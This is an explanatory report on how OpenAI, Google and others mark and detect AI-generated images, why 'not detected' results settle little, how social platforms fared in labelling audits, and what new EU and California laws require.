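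Reading the hidden message is harder than detecting that a watermark is present. After the most severe combinations of edits, the decoder correctly recovered 89.46% of the message's bits. A detector may therefore still find SynthID in a damaged image without recovering a reliable identifier.

These results come from SynthID's own developers. They mainly measure how well the watermark withstands ordinary editing, not determined attempts to remove it. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible. The paper appeared seven months before OpenAI adopted SynthID, so OpenAI's version may perform differently.

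The false alarm rate of 0.1% is well below the 0.5% upper limit OpenAI gave for its classifier, but it is still a problem for mass scanning. OpenAI's documentation does not give an error rate for its image checks.

### OpenAI's public checking tool

OpenAI also previewed a public tool in the May announcement, at openai.com/verify, where anyone can upload an image and check it for OpenAI's credentials and watermark. On 31 July it added support for audio, which carries SynthID but no C2PA record, and an API that lets organisations build the checks into their own software. The tool has since begun accepting PDFs, which it checks for C2PA metadata.

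At the same time, OpenAI became a "conforming" generator under C2PA's certification programme, which gives platforms a recognised way to read and pass on its credentials. Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification relies largely on companies' own reports and involves no inspection of source code, so conformance is not an independent security audit.

The developer guide, OpenAI's *Content provenance*, includes a sample result for an image. It has one entry for each signal:

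| Field | C2PA entry | SynthID entry |
|---|---|---|
| `outcome` | `detected` | `not_detected` |
| `validation_state` | `trusted` | no such field |
| `issuer` | `OpenAI OpCo, LLC` | no such field |
| `model` | `gpt-image` | `null` |
| `generated_at` | `2026-07-27T18:34:12Z` | `null` |

Each entry also has a `type` field, which names the signal. Above the two entries, `object` identifies the response as a provenance check, and `created_at` gives the time of the check in seconds since the start of 1970. The values are only illustrative. The sample's `created_at` is 5 May 2026, almost 12 weeks before the image was supposedly created.

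The `outcome` field shows whether the tool found the signal. For C2PA, "detected" means the file has a credential that names OpenAI as the issuer and records an AI-generation step. A photograph with a valid credential from a camera maker therefore gets "not detected", although the other fields can still describe that credential.

The `validation_state` field gives the result of the C2PA checks as trusted, valid, invalid or not present. OpenAI accepts either "trusted" or "valid" for a positive result. "Valid" is weaker evidence than "trusted" because, under C2PA's definitions, it does not establish that the certificate comes from an accepted issuer. The guide does not explain how OpenAI confirms the issuer's identity in such cases.

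The `issuer` field names the organisation that signed the credential. The `model` and `generated_at` fields give the generator and the time of creation, if the signal provides them. The watermark entry here has neither, because the tool found no watermark.

There is no overall verdict, so the user has to interpret the two entries. In this example, the trusted credential is strong evidence that the image came from OpenAI, and the missing watermark does not weaken that evidence. Later editing probably didn't remove the watermark, because it would normally have broken the credential too. The image might have come from a model whose output OpenAI does not watermark. OpenAI says its API omits watermarks for some models it plans to retire soon.

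A positive result does not show how much of an image is AI-made. If a user uploads a real photo and asks ChatGPT to brighten the sky, the edited photo could carry the same signals as a fully generated image. OpenAI's help page therefore describes a positive result as evidence that one of its tools processed the content. The result also gives no information about the user or the prompt.

### Why "not detected" settles nothing

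An image can get two "not detected" results because it is a real photograph or because another company's model produced it. An OpenAI image can also get them if it predates the signals, or if it lost its metadata and its watermark did not survive heavy cropping or compression.

DALL·E 3 images are especially likely to fall into the last group. OpenAI's documentation lists only C2PA and SynthID as signals the tool checks in images. It mentions the 2024 classifier as a source of lessons for the new tool, not as part of it. OpenAI removed DALL·E 3 from the API a week before announcing its use of SynthID, and has not described a way to add watermarks to images already in circulation.

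The public tool can therefore recognise a DALL·E 3 image made before May 2026 only through its C2PA record. It should find nothing in screenshots of such images or in originals made before February 2024, which lack that record. OpenAI designed the classifier for these unmarked images, but the public did not get access to it when the checking tool became available in 2026.

OpenAI had good reasons to treat the two tools differently. A trusted credential is less likely to mislead people than a classifier's estimate. The SynthID check also involves a statistical judgement, but the API returns only "detected" or "not detected", which helps a forger less than the classifier's numerical score would.

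Forgers can still submit altered versions until one passes. Young and colleagues recommend that companies add further safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or unique keys, before opening watermark detectors to the public. OpenAI limits how many checks an organisation can run and forbids repeated queries aimed at removing a watermark. Newsrooms, fact-checkers and researchers can apply for higher limits.

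### Google's SynthID portal

OpenAI's tool recognises only OpenAI's signals, so someone with a picture of unknown origin might have to try several companies' tools. Google has started to address this with a shared portal for SynthID. *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) announced the portal in May 2025, and Google initially limited access to selected testers, including journalists and researchers. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced the wider launch on 7 October 2026.

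The portal checks images, video and audio for watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. Google says support for Apple will follow soon. Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, criticises this requirement because it excludes people without one of these accounts.

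For video and audio, Google's SynthID Detector portal marks the segments that contain a watermark. The portal sets daily limits and bans automated bulk checking, according to Rijo (2026), *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. Google tells users that the portal "is not a general AI detector". It will find no watermark in an image from a company that does not use SynthID, or in most images made before a company adopted it.

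The volume of marked content has grown quickly. Gowal and colleagues reported more than ten billion marked images and video frames in October 2025. Google's count had passed 100 billion images and videos by 19 May 2026, according to Rijo, and gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026) gives that higher total for October. The last two figures imply that companies marked roughly 570 million items a day over the summer. Google says people make about 1 million verification requests a day, or around one for every 570 newly marked items.

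## Whether provenance tools can curb deepfakes

For a provenance tool to reduce the harm from a deepfake, four steps must all succeed:

1. Marking: the generator marks the image, or leaves traces that a classifier can recognise.
2. Survival: the mark or traces last until the image reaches its audience.
3. Checking: a platform or a viewer looks for them.
4. Effect: the result changes what people believe or do.

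Losses at each step multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that generators mark 60% of deepfakes, 70% of those marks survive, platforms or viewers check 30% of the surviving marks, and half of the checks change what someone believes or does. The tools would then make a difference for 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6.3% of deepfakes. If every generator marked its output, the figure would rise only to 10.5%. Doubling the rate of checking instead would raise it to 12.6%.

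The multiplication is exact only if each percentage is measured on images that got through the earlier steps. Averages over all images can mislead because the steps may not be independent. A platform that preserves credentials is probably also more likely to display them, so more images would get through both steps than the separate averages suggest. Deliberate forgers have the opposite effect because they avoid marks where they can and remove the rest. The deepfakes that the tools catch are therefore probably less harmful than the ones they miss, and helping with 6% of deepfakes could prevent much less than 6% of the harm.

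### Generators that leave no mark

People who want to deceive can use a generator that doesn't mark its output. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a March 2026 audit by Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, lists this among the problems that are harder than labelling known AI content. A classifier could in principle recognise unmarked images, but OpenAI's covered only images from DALL·E 3.

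Provenance labeling can differ even between one company's products. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), OpenAI attached Content Credentials to clips from its Sora video app, but the version of Sora for software developers added neither credentials nor the visible watermark. Services that removed the visible watermark also appeared online within weeks of the app's launch.

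Supporters of marking can reply that much misuse is casual. People who want a quick partisan joke or a picture for a spam page tend to use a popular app rather than look for an obscure generator. Platformer observed in May 2024 that most of the outlandish AI images getting press coverage seemed to be ordinary spam, which used clickbait to build an audience and then sold that audience low-quality goods. Marks from a few large companies could cover a lot of this material.

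Marking AI-generated content can reduce the number of unlabelled fakes without doing much against a competent disinformation campaign. Its overall benefit depends on what share of harmful deepfakes comes from mainstream products, which the platform audits did not measure.

### What platforms do with the marks

In October 2025, The Washington Post tested whether social platforms preserve and check a video's provenance credentials. Its reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that the file's credentials named OpenAI and generative AI, and posted it to eight major platforms using the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed anything about the video's origin, and it put the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to see.

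The Post used only one clip, so its test doesn't measure how often each platform fails. For its much larger October 2025 audit, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app generator but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own tools.

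Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the AI content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

In the March audit, whether an item got a label depended on the tool that made it, the device used to upload it and the platform. Incompatible marks explain some of the failures. Meta did not seem to attach Content Credentials to images from its Meta AI tool, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. According to *AI disclosure on social media* by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Meta AI instead used IPTC's metadata field for recording how an image was made. Instagram recognised some of these images, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

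The March figures for mainstream generators combine the chances that content is marked, that the mark survives and that the platform checks for it. If 60% of deepfakes came from such generators and a label made a difference half the time (both numbers are invented), labelling at LinkedIn's rate would help with about 20% of deepfakes and labelling at Instagram's rate with about 4%. These estimates are probably too high, because Indicator used generators from three companies that had all promised to support marking.

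A platform may notice the mark without showing users a label. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and helps lead C2PA, told Indicator in October 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

People can also check images themselves, but Google's figures suggest that few do. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies whose products generate images, video or audio. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that they found none at seven of the companies. Only one of the other six had a detector that identified every test image from the company's own generator.

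### What labels do to belief

There is less evidence about how labels affect viewers. Arosha Bandara of the Open University in Britain and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo in Sri Lanka found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively told people it was fake, The Washington Post reported. But people can understand a label and still share the picture. Someone who dislikes a candidate might pass on a labelled image of the candidate taking a bribe because it expresses what they already think.

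Labels also describe how an image was made, not whether its message is true. Indicator's March audit lists users' difficulty interpreting AI labels as a separate problem from platforms' failure to apply them.

Partial labelling may even help the fakes that escape it. Psychologists call this risk the implied truth effect: when some false items carry warnings, people may take the absence of a warning as a sign that an item is true. A small shift in that direction is reasonable, but the audits suggest it should be very small. Take an imaginary feed of 1,000 pictures, 100 of them AI-made, on a platform that never labels a real picture by mistake:

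| Share of AI pictures labelled | AI pictures left unlabelled | AI share of all unlabelled pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10.0% |
| 14% | 86 | 8.7% |
| 33% | 67 | 6.9% |
| 67% | 33 | 3.5% |

At Instagram's labelling rate of 14%, a viewer can infer almost nothing from a missing label. At 67%, a missing label is more informative, but a forger also gains more by avoiding one. As labelling improves, deliberate deceptions will probably make up a larger share of the AI pictures that remain unlabelled.

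### Real footage dismissed as fake

Deepfakes also help people deny real events. A politician filmed taking a bribe can claim that AI made the video, and the claim becomes more plausible as fakes improve. This advantage is usually called the liar's dividend. Sam Gregory, executive director of WITNESS, told Indicator that the issue was "the erosion of trust in visual truth itself" as well as individual deepfakes.

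Tools that look for marks left by AI generators do little to stop politicians from dismissing real footage as fake. If OpenAI's detector finds no signal in a real bribery video, the politician in it can say that another company's generator made it. Classifiers can make matters worse by wrongly flagging real footage, as online detectors did with the video of Yangon's former chief minister.

Supporters of C2PA argue more convincingly that camera credentials can also serve as evidence that a photograph is real. The Nikon case showed that a camera's signature can be wrong, but it is still much better evidence than a witness's word alone.

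Most genuine footage, however, has no such signature. If viewers come to expect one, a bystander who films a police beating on an old phone may find it harder to convince them. Bandara described this danger to the Post as a "potential dystopia" in which people mistrust every photograph and video until someone authenticates it. Signed cameras would then help well-equipped news organisations and hurt the people whose evidence is already easiest to dismiss. Platforms would also have to stop removing credentials, since the same process can strip them from both AI images and photographs.

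### Sexual deepfakes and voice scams

Some deepfakes do harm even when nobody believes them. A fake sexual image can humiliate the person it depicts and help others harass them, even if it is labeled as AI-generated. Provenance tools could work at every step and still leave most of that harm in place. A surviving mark might help an investigator identify the company whose tool made the image, but the victim needs someone to prevent the image or take it down.

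Legislators have started to treat sexual deepfakes separately. The EU now prohibits AI systems whose purpose is to generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material, and the grace period ended on 2 December 2026, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*. To deal with deepfakes, including explicit ones, California has updated its civil and criminal laws on impersonation and the use of people's likenesses, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

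A voice scam depends on the victim believing the fake, but a label is unlikely to appear in time to warn them. A watermark in cloned audio won't help a grandparent on the phone unless the phone company or the handset checks for it during the call.

### Who should fix it

OpenAI says no company or technique can curb deepfakes alone. In its May 2026 announcement, it wrote that "No single provenance technique is enough on its own" and called for shared standards, durable watermarks and public verification. Two years earlier, Sandhini Agarwal had told Platformer that OpenAI was one actor among many and described deepfakes as "a collective action problem". The confusion over Meta AI's metadata supports her view, since a mark achieves little if other companies' software doesn't look for it. But companies can also use this argument to justify waiting for others to act.

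Casey Newton, Platformer's founder, suggested in May 2024 that platforms might eventually treat credentials like passports and refuse to display posts without them. He thought it more likely that platforms would limit the reach of such posts, for example by showing them to an account's followers but not promoting them in ranked feeds. Limiting reach would avoid the uncertainty about how viewers react to labels, because fewer people would see the image. But it would currently penalise nearly all genuine photographs. Newton noted that most media on social platforms probably comes from tools that don't add credentials. Restricting reach would be easier to defend if it applied only to images with a detected AI mark that also broke a platform's rules on deception.

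C2PA's supporters tend to attribute the failures to slow adoption. Christa Muldoon, a Google spokesperson, told the Post that adoption would take time, and Parsons expected more platforms to display credentials within months of the October 2025 audit. Indicator's March results partly support his prediction. Less patient supporters include Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, who told Indicator that platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will.

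The critics mostly accept the technology but object to how companies have used it. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at UC Berkeley who co-founded a deepfake detection firm, said Indicator's first audit suggested that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Gregory accused technology executives of not taking the loss of trust seriously. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI asked companies to name any real technical obstacles so that others could help, instead of using complexity "as a shield for inaction".

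The audits support the critics more than the companies. A platform that labels only videos from its own generator has shown that it can display a label. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled AI content at more than four times Instagram's rate in March 2026, so technical difficulty can't explain all of Instagram's failures. David Evan Harris, a UC Berkeley scholar who helped write California's transparency law, concluded from the March audit that people cannot take the companies' voluntary commitments seriously.

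### What the EU and California require

Several of the promises that companies made voluntarily are now legal duties, and others follow soon:

| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU: new generative AI systems must mark their output |
| 2 August 2026 | California: large AI providers must mark media and offer a free detection tool |
| 30 September 2026 | California: these duties extend to smaller providers |
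| 2 December 2026 | EU: the marking duty extends to systems already on the market before August |
| 1 January 2027 | California: large platforms must show provenance data and not knowingly remove it |
| 1 January 2028 | California: new cameras and phones must embed provenance data by default |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires AI providers to mark their output, and it requires people and organisations that use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes. The December date for older systems comes from a press release by the European Commission (2026), the EU's executive body. According to the Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), content generated and released before 2 August needs no mark, so the marking requirement does not cover DALL·E 3 images already in circulation by then. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of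 worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, sets out how companies can comply. Section 1 deals with marking and detection by providers, and Section 2 with labelling by professional users. OpenAI has signed Section 1, which had 103 signatories on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). The list did not include Midjourney, TikTok or xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. The marking duty also applies to providers that don't sign, but they must find another way to show that they comply.

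California's AI Transparency Act originally covered generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000, an amendment Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, removed that threshold with immediate effect. It also renamed the required detector a "disclosure verification tool". The amendment, reproduced in CalMatters (2026), requires the tool to be free and publicly accessible, to accept uploaded files or links, and to work through an API. A provider may set reasonable limits to prevent misuse, but a tool open only to approved researchers, as the DALL·E 3 classifier was, would not qualify.

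These laws should help most with marking. They require every provider in their scope to do what some companies had promised to do, and California's hidden mark must identify the provider, the system and its version, and when the content was made or changed. But neither law can make a forger use a compliant generator. Enforcement may also be weak in California, where the penalty was $5,000 per violation per day when the act took effect, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. A single violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million, which a large AI company could easily afford.

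Both systems also include provisions meant to make marks last. The EU code generally calls for providers to use several layers of marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). California requires the hidden mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only as far as that is technically feasible. C2PA metadata alone can hardly meet that standard, so providers will probably need watermarks as well.

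California goes furthest in requiring platforms to check for provenance data. From January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must detect this data, tell users clearly if it identifies content as AI-generated, and let them inspect it. In 2025, The Washington Post found that all eight platforms it tested failed to do this. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), exempts marks that don't follow a widely adopted specification from a standards body. Platforms may therefore have no duty to look for SynthID, Google's watermark, in a picture that has lost its C2PA record. In the EU, Article 50 places duties on AI providers and professional users, so it does not itself require social networks to look for marks in what their members upload.

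The free tools that California requires have to recognise only their own provider's content. SB 1000 lets providers direct users to a compatible third-party tool instead, which could encourage shared checkers like Google's SynthID portal. The amendment also bars providers from demanding more personal information than they strictly need, so Google might have to justify making people sign in to its portal.

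SB 1000 also ended the requirement that providers offer users a visible label for their AI images. Viewers in California will therefore depend more on what platforms choose to make prominent, and no display rule can determine how viewers react to it. The Office of Senator Josh Becker acknowledges in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) that transparency alone cannot prevent election misinformation or fraud, and presents the law as a way to help voters and journalists verify where content came from.
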